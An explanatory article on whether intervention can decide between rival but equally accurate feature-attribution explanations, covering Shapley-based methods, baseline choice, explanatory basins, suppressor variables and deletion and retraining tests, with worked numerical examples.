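# Causal validation of feature attributions: how to decide which of several stable explanations reflects the real mechanism

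## What is a feature attribution, and what is an explanatory basin?

A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output, such as a tumour's gene readings into a diagnosis, or a loan applicant's age and earnings into a probability of default. Many models contain too many fitted numbers for anyone to work out from them why the model produced a given output. People often use a feature attribution instead, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. Doctors, auditors and scientists use these scores to question a decision, look for faults in a model, or choose which genes to study next.

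An analyst can train a model twice on the same data and get two models that predict equally well but whose attributions point to different features. Over hundreds of repetitions, the attributions may form a few stable groups, called explanatory basins. Causal validation is the attempt to decide between these groups by intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and observing what follows.

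### Scores and baselines

An attribution always involves a comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, write a model as a function $f$ that takes a vector $x$ of $d$ features to a single number. An attribution is then a vector $\phi$ of $d$ signed numbers, and most methods aim for scores that add up to a particular difference:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

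Here $x'$ is the baseline, the reference input that represents the absence of the features. If a credit model outputs 0.7 for an applicant and 0.4 for the baseline, the attribution divides the difference of 0.3 among the applicant's features.

A baseline is necessary because a model built for $d$ inputs cannot run on fewer, so an "absent" feature still needs a value. Analysts use zeros, the average of the data, a random training case or, for an image, a blurred copy. None of these choices is neutral. In a photograph, for example, a zero is a black pixel, which is part of what the picture shows.

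An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how attributions depend on the baseline. Take the model $f = x_1x_2$ and the input (1,1). With a baseline of (0,0), the two features get equal credit, (½, ½), because neither has any effect without the other. With a baseline of (1,0), the second feature gets all the credit, (0,1), because only it differs from the baseline. Both attributions are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline.

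When a method switches off some features, the analyst must also choose a rule for handling the absent ones. With the interventional rule, the analyst replaces them with baseline values and leaves the other features unchanged, even if the resulting combination never occurs in reality. With the conditional rule, the analyst averages the model's output over cases in which the present features have their actual values. The two rules give the same result only when the features are statistically independent, which real features seldom are.

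### SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients

The best-known rule for sharing out the difference comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players who earn a payoff together should divide it. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output, measured from the baseline, when only the features in the group $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

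The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding feature $i$, over all possible orders.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties: the scores add up to the total payoff, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and when two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the two games. The proof takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't help in choosing a baseline or a rule for absent features.

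SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as players in a cooperative game and reports each one's Shapley value. An exact calculation needs the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets or exploits the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, runs the model on many altered copies of the input. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of this simple model are the attribution.

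Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and records along the way how steeply the output responds to each feature. A feature's score is the average of that steepness, multiplied by the distance the feature has travelled. With $\Delta=x-x'$ for the whole move, $s$ for the fraction of it completed and $\partial_i f$ for the steepness in feature $i$, the score is

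$$\phi_i=\Delta_i\int_0^1 \partial_i f(x'+s\Delta)\,ds$$

These methods often disagree about the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. According to the survey, such a disagreement reflects something about the model only if both methods use the same baseline and other settings. To compare models, an analyst should keep the method and its settings fixed, so that any difference between the explanations comes from the models.

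### Why many models fit equally well

Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), gave the name Rashomon effect to the existence of many different models with nearly the same error. The name refers to Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses to one crime give incompatible accounts of it. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose accuracy lies within a stated tolerance of the best. With $L$ for a model's error, $f^*$ for the best model and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, it is

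$$\{f : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

The analyst chooses the tolerance. Marx, Calmon and Ustun used one percentage point for their main results in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), but a stricter analyst could treat two models as unequal when they would count them as equal.

Such sets can be large because data constrain a model only at the inputs they contain. When two features carry overlapping information, a model can use either or both with almost no change in its errors. Flexible models such as neural networks can fit the same data in even more ways.

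A pipeline is everything used to produce a model: the data, preprocessing, architecture, hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and random seeds. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller, Dan Moldovan and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data from the same source set aside for testing. Those models may behave quite differently once conditions change.

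Two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attribution scores for the same input, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls explanatory multiplicity. The contradiction then carries over to any action based on the scores, such as editing the model or advising someone on what to change to get a different decision.

### Three models that accuracy cannot separate

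Suppose that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are identical in every training case, and that the outcome is $2x_1$ plus random noise. Model A computes $2x_1$, model B computes $2x_2$ and model C computes $x_1+x_2$. When both features equal $t$, all three models output $2t$. They therefore make the same errors on every training case, and on every test case if the test data come from the same source.

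The table shows each model's output for the four combinations of 0 and 1, and its attribution at the input (1,1) with a baseline of zero.

| Model | Formula | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,1) | Attribution at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| B | $2x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| C | $x_1+x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) |

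In the Shapley calculation for model A, adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 2. Adding it second does the same, because $x_2$ has no effect on the output. The average is therefore 2, and the same reasoning gives $x_2$ a score of 0. For each of the three models, integrated gradients gives the same scores as Shapley, since the gradient of a linear model is constant. LIME does too, provided that it switches features between their actual and baseline values and fits its linear model without a complexity penalty. The choice of method therefore cannot explain why the three lists differ.

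The choice of rule for absent features can make this difference disappear. If the features average zero over the data, the conditional rule gives A, B and C the same attribution, (1,1). Once $x_1$ is known to be 1, $x_2$ must be 1 as well, so the expected output is already 2 for every model. Knowing only $x_2$ has the same effect. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets the full 2 and the other gets nothing, which averages to (1,1) over the two orders. The conditional rule cannot distinguish the models because it evaluates them only at inputs that the data contain, where all three give the same output. Sarpong and Commey regard the interventional rule as the natural one for debugging and finding mechanisms, and the conditional rule as the natural one for predictive importance under the observed data.

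*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes another solution: fix the list of concepts, the baseline for absence and the additive form of the explanation before training, so that every model the training can produce shares them. This makes attributions comparable between runs. It would not by itself settle the example, because A, B and C already share their features, baseline and additive form.

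Averaging the scores does not help either. The mean of A's and B's scores is (1,1), which suggests a model that relies equally on both features. Neither A nor B does this, so if the pipeline only produces models like them, the average describes a model that the pipeline never returns.

There are infinitely many candidates besides these three, because any model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with $w_1+w_2=2$ fits the data equally well. For example, $3x_1-x_2$ fits and has the attribution (3, −1), so the data do not determine even the sign of a feature's score.

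### Explanatory basins

In the example, the models that fit best form an unbroken line, but a given pipeline may reach only a few places on it. An explanatory basin is a group of similar attribution vectors that repeated training of one pipeline keeps producing. The term comes from early versions of *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, a paper that Chama Bensmail first posted in December 2025. The paper presents EvoXplain, a procedure that trains a pipeline many times, computes one attribution vector per model and looks for clusters among the vectors.

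Bensmail measures similarity by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. The distance between A and B is 1, and between A and C about 0.29. The phrase "keeps reaching" in the definition excludes the occasional odd run. In the October 2026 version of the paper, Bensmail calls basins "regions" and warns that how many appear depends partly on the attribution method.

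The same data can produce one basin, two or none, according to the pipeline. Consider three ways of fitting a linear model to the example:

- With a penalty on the squares of the weights, equal weights are the cheapest way to fit the data. Every run ends close to model C, and there is one basin.
- With a rule that keeps a single feature and breaks ties at random, about half the runs return A and half return B. There are two basins, and their average lies in neither.
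- With gradient descent (repeated small corrections that reduce the error) and no penalty, each correction changes both weights by the same amount, because the two features are identical. The gap between the weights stays whatever it was at the random start. The runs scatter along the line without forming separate groups, though a clustering program may cut the scatter into groups all the same.

A basin is therefore a property of the pipeline, and the share of runs that fall into it does not measure whether its explanation is true. If the single-feature rule broke ties by taking whichever column comes first in the data file, every run would return A. If the columns were swapped, every run would return B, although neither the world nor the accuracy had changed. Bensmail similarly argues that a gene's recurrence across many resamplings of the data shows that the pipeline reliably produces it,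 but does not establish that it reflects the underlying biology.

In the early versions of EvoXplain, Bensmail did not rank the basins and made no claim about what causes them. She described the procedure as "a diagnostic view rather than a decision rule". She said the choice between basins should rest on domain knowledge, validation or regulation, but left open how to make that choice using evidence.

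*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) had already described a way to produce rival explanations deliberately. The analyst trains a model, marks the inputs that weigh most in its explanations, penalises the next model for using them, and repeats. According to the paper, the search has covered the space of possible models once accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. That claim is too strong for the example above. A search that starts from A finds B in the second round, but one that starts from C marks both features at once, loses accuracy in the second round, and stops without finding A or B.

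*Right for the Right Reasons* states that it is not known which reasons are best, and that a domain expert should inspect the models and select one. An expert who already knows that $x_1$ drives the outcome can pick A. In exploratory research nobody knows this yet, and analysts often compute the attribution to find it out. Knowing what drives the outcome is also not enough to determine whether the analyst's particular model computes $2x_1$ or $2x_2$.

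## What would it mean for one basin to show the real mechanism?

"The real mechanism" can mean the computation inside one trained model, what a pipeline tends to produce, or the process in the world that causes the outcome. An analyst who asks what a model computes and an expert who asks what drives an outcome might both use the phrase, but for different things. Two basins contradict each other only when people read them as accounts of the world.

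### One phrase, three questions

Suppose a bank's credit model rejects an applicant, and she wants to know why that model turned her down, regardless of what other models the bank might have trained. She is asking about the model mechanism, which is the computation by which one particular trained model turns inputs into outputs. In the earlier example, the attribution (2,0) is correct for model A and (0,2) is correct for model B. These attributions describe different models, so they don't conflict, and neither basin is more correct than the other. An analyst who has model A can find out which basin describes it by computing its attribution. A faulty attribution method could still misdescribe the model, but choosing the other basin would not fix that.

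Someone who plans to retrain the model may care more about the pipeline. Bensmail takes this view in EvoXplain and treats explanations as samples from the training procedure, not as properties of a single model. The correct answer is then a distribution over explanations. If the pipeline breaks ties at random between basins A and B, the complete answer is that half the runs return each. Sometimes the answer must also specify a training setting. When Bensmail trained logistic regression models on breast cancer data, the strength of the penalty on large weights determined which basin the runs reached.

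A biologist usually wants the world mechanism, the causal process that produces the outcome. As a claim about that process, (2,0) means that raising $x_1$ by one unit while holding $x_2$ fixed raises the outcome by 2, and that raising $x_2$ alone has no effect. (0,2) means the reverse. At most one of these claims is true, and both may be false, because the outcome could depend equally on the two features, or a hidden variable could drive both features and the outcome. In the example, the outcome is defined as $2x_1$ plus noise, so A matches the world mechanism.

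### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have argued over a similar distinction in the debate about absent features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, gave the two positions the names in their title. Both positions accept Shapley's formula and disagree about the rule for absent features, which determines $v(S)$. Let $x$ be the input under explanation, $X$ a random case from the data, and $\bar S$ the set of absent features. The interventional and conditional definitions, before subtracting the average output, are

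$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Here the interventional definition uses the whole dataset as its baseline rather than a single input. The table applies both definitions to models A and B at the input (1,1), for data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and have mean zero.

| Features present | A, interventional | A, conditional | B, interventional | B, conditional |
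|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

For model A, the two definitions differ only when $x_2$ alone is present. Under the conditional definition, knowing $x_2$ also determines $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets a score of 1 even though model A never uses it.

Models A and B thus form two basins under the interventional definition but one under the conditional definition, so anyone who reports a number of basins should say which definition they used.

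*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form of this result. The data manifold is the region of input space where real cases lie. If $d$ hidden variables generate $n$ features with little noise, the features satisfy $n-d$ constraints, and adding a multiple of a constraint to a model leaves its output on the data unchanged. In the example, the constraint is $x_1-x_2=0$, and subtracting $2(x_1-x_2)$ from model A gives model B. Conditional Shapley values depend only on a model's output on the data, so they are the same for any two models that agree there.

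Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. An auditor who relied on the interventional score could conclude that the bias was gone, even though the network treated almost everyone as before.

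Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had argued for the opposite choice. With an example much like model A, they show that the conditional rule gives credit to a feature that the function ignores. They trace the error to a confusion between an object's true features and the numbers entered into the algorithm. The true features may cause one another or share causes, but the entered numbers affect only the output, so an analyst can change one without changing the rest. To find the effect of one entered number, the analyst should therefore average over the others without conditioning on it. This requires no causal knowledge of the world, only the fact that the inputs cause the output.

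Each side also ran experiments, but its definition of the correct answer largely determined the results. Janzing and colleagues scored both rules on linear models and defined the correct attribution as each feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the mean, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value for a linear model. Frye and colleagues generated outliers in which five of 20 features broke the usual correlations, trained models that detected the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features ranked highest. The interventional rule failed in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. But this standard was based on how the data were generated, and a model may detect the outliers correctly while also using other features.

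Frye and colleagues raise a stronger objection when they diagnose those failures. Replacing absent features with values from other cases creates combinations that look like outliers, so the rule measures how the model responds to inputs it would rarely or never receive. Those responses are still facts about the model's mechanism, but they may be of little use to someone who only wants to understand its decisions about real cases.

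Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and illustrate each option with an experiment. In the loan experiment, they trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then set the features to their averages one by one, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional score measures the effect of setting a feature to its average.

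Chen and colleagues' biological experiment bears more directly on discovery. They took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores at each position in the ranking. When they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight across correlated genes, interventional scores did about as well, so changing the model had much the same effect as changing the definition of the score.

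### Association is not cause

The gene experiment does not establish that conditional scores reveal the world mechanism. In that simulation, the 40 genes produced the response by construction, and there was no hidden common cause or effect of the response to distort the ranking. A real gene may be active because of a disease, or alongside the gene that causes it. Chen and colleagues want to spread credit across correlated genes because they are choosing candidates for further testing, and a few noncausal genes on the list do little harm for that purpose.

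Frye and colleagues' own analysis shows that, under the conditional definition, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ becomes $p(y\mid x_S)$, the probability of the outcome given the known features, when a model predicts the true probabilities perfectly. The scores then describe how well the features predict the outcome, which is a fact about association. They can also give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and the conditional scores gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input. This helps an auditor looking for stand-ins for a sensitive attribute, but it misleads anyone who wants to know which features the model uses.

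*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another definition, in which changing one feature also changes the features it causes in the world. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the example, model A still gets (2,0), because setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$. Model B gets (1,1), because setting $x_1$ now changes $x_2$, which B uses. The analyst has to supply the causal relations among the features, and the scores explain the model's prediction without establishing what causes the outcome. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of definition as a source of controversy.

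Sarpong and Commey call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties the analyst prefers. That is a fair reply when two methods disagree about one model. It doesn't rule out the question for rival basins, because the method is fixed, the models differ, and the rival claims about the world are true or false whichever properties the analyst prefers.

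### When a correct account of the model is wrong about the world

Even a model that makes no errors can mislead us about the world. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* because brain researchers often read a model's weights as a map of brain function. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, and weights that predict well may not show that.

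A simple version has two measurements. Let $z$ be the signal of interest and $d$ an unrelated disturbance, with

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d,\qquad y=z$$

The model $x_1-x_2$ predicts $y$ perfectly because the disturbance cancels. Its weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in magnitude, even though $x_2$ is statistically independent of $y$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by removing noise from $x_1$.

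If $z=1$ and $d=2$, the input is (3,2) and the outcome is 1. With averages of zero, the interventional Shapley values are (3,−2). If $z$ and $d$ are also independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the best guess of $z$ from $x_1=3$ is 1.5. The conditional values are then (1.25,−0.25), so the suppressor's score is closer to zero but does not disappear. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists both versions of SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

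They also give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a large score for age could wrongly conclude that age affects the risk of the disease.

Three changes to the example show how far the model and the world can come apart.

| Change | Effect on the model's output | Effect on the outcome $y$ |
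|---|---|---|
| Enter a value of $x_2$ one unit higher and leave $x_1$ alone | Falls by 1 | None |
| Raise the disturbance $d$ itself by one unit, so that both measurements rise | None | None |
| Enter a value of $x_1$ one unit higher and leave $x_2$ alone | Rises by 1 | None |

Neither measurement causes the outcome, and $x_1$ is an effect of it, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. The attribution (3,−2) still describes the model correctly, because changing either input changes the output. Since $x_1-x_2$ is the only linear model without error, repeated training with enough data and no penalty would reach the same basin every time. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that the attribution describes the world.

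Haufe and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. In the linear example, scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output (how far the two vary together) meets this standard. This gives $x_2$ a score of zero and $x_1$ a positive score, so the standard still allows a method to assign importance to an effect of the outcome.

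The standard can also reject real causes. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is associated with the lamp, but flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. An association test on single features would discard both causes. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance as this kind of association, tests methods on linear data, and leaves non-linear cases to future work.

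### What a causal test has to show

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that, roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. The intervention must set $X$ independently of its usual causes, must not affect $Y$ by any route that bypasses $X$, and must not be correlated with other causes of $Y$. Raising the disturbance $d$ is therefore not an intervention on $x_2$ alone, because it also changes $x_1$.

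These conditions are easy to meet in a computer, where an analyst can overwrite one input and rerun the model while everything else stays the same. Experiments in the world need much more care, because an intervention such as a drug that blocks one gene's product may affect others too. Woodward also asks over what range of interventions a relation holds. A model may respond to $x_1$ in one part of the input space and ignore it in another, so a test at a few points supports a claim only about similar points.

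Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, distinguishes three levels of causal question. In the running example they are:

- **Association:** does $x_1$ predict the outcome? It does, and so does $x_2$, equally well. Evidence of this kind cannot separate A from B.
- **Intervention:** what happens to the output if someone sets $x_1$ to 1 while $x_2$ stays at 0? Model A returns 2 and model B returns 0.
- **Counterfactual:** for this particular applicant, would the decision have been different if her $x_1$ had been different?

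Evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher level. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to language models that refuse harmful requests. If the values inside one layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is readable from that layer. If overwriting those values changes how often the model refuses, she can claim that effect only under the conditions she tested. Neither result shows that she has found *the* refusal mechanism.

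Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without further supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a deterministic network, where a researcher can rerun the same input with any change she can specify. Joshi and colleagues also require her to specify what else should stay fixed during the change, which is harder. Counterfactual claims about the world face a more basic obstacle, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient without the treatment she received.

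Describing a mechanism takes more than listing causes. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000) that a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce a result. Craver later proposed testing whether a part belongs to a mechanism by checking that changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa.

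By this standard an attribution shows very little of a mechanism, since it gives one number per input and doesn't describe how the mechanism is organised. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ both return 1 at the input (1,1), and with a baseline of (0,0) both have the attribution (½, ½). But at (1,0) the product is 0 and the average is ½, because only the product needs both features. If a basin contained explanations of only the prediction at (1,1), models with either mechanism could fall into it.

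Two networks can also compute the same function by different steps. One might double $x_1$ directly, while another adds $x_1+x_2$ to $x_1-x_2$. Any change to the inputs has the same effect on both outputs, so we could tell the networks apart only by examining their internal computations.

### Stating the claim before testing it

Joshi and colleagues argue that a researcher who makes a claim about a model's workings should name three things: an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer her question if she could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes she makes to estimate it. The equivalence class is the set of explanations she cannot tell apart with her evidence. Evidence identifies an estimand up to such a class when the estimand has the same value for every explanation in the class and different values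 for different classes.

They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, collecting more test data in which $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ will never distinguish A from B.

On this view, a claim can fail because its evidence comes from a lower level than the claim, as when a researcher infers an effect from a correlation. It can also fail when the evidence comes from the right level but fits several explanations. A common example is the claim that a set of components is *the* mechanism because changing it changes the behaviour, when changing other components might have the same effect.

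Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals and found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. That figure reflects loose wording more than false findings, because the researchers assigned causal levels to verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use only by convention.

Some researchers would avoid searching for a true mechanism. Neel Nanda and colleagues propose choosing measurable tasks that stand in for a practical goal and judging explanations by whether they help with those tasks. An analyst could keep whichever basin is more useful. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if we can rule out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. In the example, advice based on A or B works equally well as long as the two features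 move together, but advice based on B fails if someone changes $x_1$ alone.

A claim about models A, B and C in the form that Joshi and colleagues recommend might use as its estimand the change in output when $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ stays at 0. The intervention overwrites only $x_1$. The output changes by 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so a change of 2 identifies A among the linear models that fit the data. The equivalence class still contains every network that computes $2x_1$ by different internal steps, and the result doesn't show whether $x_1$ causes the outcome in the world.

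## Does changing the inputs show which attribution is right?

Setting $x_1$ to 1 and $x_2$ to 0 is enough to tell models A, B and C apart, because each has only two inputs and a simple formula. An image classifier may have more than 100,000 inputs, and nobody can try every combination of changes. Researchers therefore use the attribution to choose which changes to test. They remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the model's output or accuracy falls. Most of these tests compare several attribution methods on one model, so they may not work for rival basins, where one method is applied to different models.

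### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test starts with one input and its attribution. The analyst replaces the feature with the highest score by a baseline value and runs the model again. She then replaces the next feature as well, and continues until no original value is left. If the attribution has ranked the features well, the output should fall early. With $x^{(i)}$ for the input after she has replaced the top $i$ features, the score is

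$$\text{Deletion}=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

and a lower score is better. An insertion test runs the other way. It starts from an input made entirely of baseline values and restores the original features, highest score first, so a higher total is better.

At the input (1,1), with zero as the baseline, model A's own attribution is (2,0), which puts $x_1$ first. Deleting $x_1$ and then $x_2$ from model A gives outputs of 0 and 0, for a score of 0. B's attribution, (0,2), puts $x_2$ first, which gives outputs of 2 and 0, for a score of 2. The lower score is better, so A's attribution wins on model A, and B's wins on model B by the same margin. On model C, both orders give 1 and then 0. The test cannot show that (1,1) describes model C better than (2,0) does, because it uses only the order of the attribution values, not their sizes.

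A good deletion score is evidence about the model, not the world. In the earlier suppressor example, deleting $x_2$ raises the output from 1 to 3, even though $x_2$ is not associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues therefore list pixel flipping, the image version of deletion, among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike the training data. In the running example the two features are always equal, so deleting one produces a case that never occurs. This does no harm with a linear formula, but a neural network can respond to unfamiliar inputs in ways that have little to do with the missing feature. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect using ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled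 photographs. The network classified 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so the original network must have failed largely because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

### The replacement value affects the result

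The analyst also has to choose what to replace a deleted feature with. Suppose a model computes $3x_1+x_2$, and the features average 0 and 4 over the data. For the input (1,5), the output is 8. The table shows the deletion test's results with two common replacements.

| Replacement | Outputs when $x_1$ goes first | Score | Outputs when $x_2$ goes first | Score | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
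| Zero | 5, 0 | 5 | 3, 0 | 3 | $x_2$ first |
| Average | 5, 4 | 9 | 7, 4 | 11 | $x_1$ first |

The attribution is (3,5) with a zero baseline and (3,1) with an average baseline. Each scores better than the other when the deletion test uses its baseline, so the test here mostly measures whether the attribution and the test share a baseline.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied the same problem in image classifiers. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including fixed colours, random noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a suitable replacement. Picard and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear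 models. If deleted features are set to zero, the best deletion order depends on each weight multiplied by the feature's value, but if random noise is added to them, it depends on the weights alone.

The insertion rankings were steadier on ResNet-50, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, while most of the deletion score came from more familiar ones. A method can therefore get a good insertion score by making the image recognisable in few steps, regardless of what the network relies on when it processes an ordinary photograph.

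A good replacement would remove the information in a region and still leave a familiar image. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both. They also give an example where filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model fails to remove the information. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The test deletes the snow first, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow, so the evidence is still there.

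Their own proposal is to search for an image that sets the input to the network's last layer to zero, and to use that image as the replacement. This image removed information more effectively than the other replacements while staying closer to the training data, but it differs greatly from one network to the next. That is acceptable for comparing methods on one network but a drawback for comparing basins, because each model would get a different baseline and the attributions would no longer measure the same thing.

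### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the effect of unfamiliar inputs with a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They computed an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the attribution had found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they chose the pixels at random or with a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using the network.

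They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features first. Accuracy still fell quickly when they removed features in that order without retraining the model, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

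On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) all did worse than random removal at every level. Averaging a method's scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, which people often do to get cleaner-looking pictures, did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random removal, though Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

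One possible reason is the shape of the removed region. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. A retrained network can often estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it cannot recover an object that has been removed entirely. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a later variant, ROAD, have a persistent bias of this sort towards blurry attribution maps. A high ROAR score may therefore reflect a map's smoothness as well as its accuracy.

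### Retraining produces a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one they explained, but they argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed inputs. That is reasonable, but the result is ambiguous when accuracy does not fall, because another feature may carry the same information.

In the three-model example, model A's attribution correctly puts $x_1$ first. ROAR removes $x_1$ from every case and trains a new model, which learns $2x_2$ and predicts as well as before. By this test $x_1$ was unimportant, yet model A's output depends only on $x_1$. Removing $x_2$, which B's attribution puts first, gives the same result, and so does removing one of the two features at random. Retraining shows whether the remaining data contain enough information to predict the outcome. It cannot show which basin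 is right when the basins arise because two features carry the same information, as they do in this example.

Hooker and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last of a set of redundant features is removed. In the example, such a fall would show that $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter jointly, but not which of them model A uses.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) explains the poor results differently. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores stay in the image. A negative score often means that a pixel supports another class more strongly than the correct one, but the pixel may still belong to the object. In one photograph of a kite, the negatively scored pixels still showed where the bird was after 90% of the pixels had been removed. A retrained network can learn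 to use these remaining pixels.

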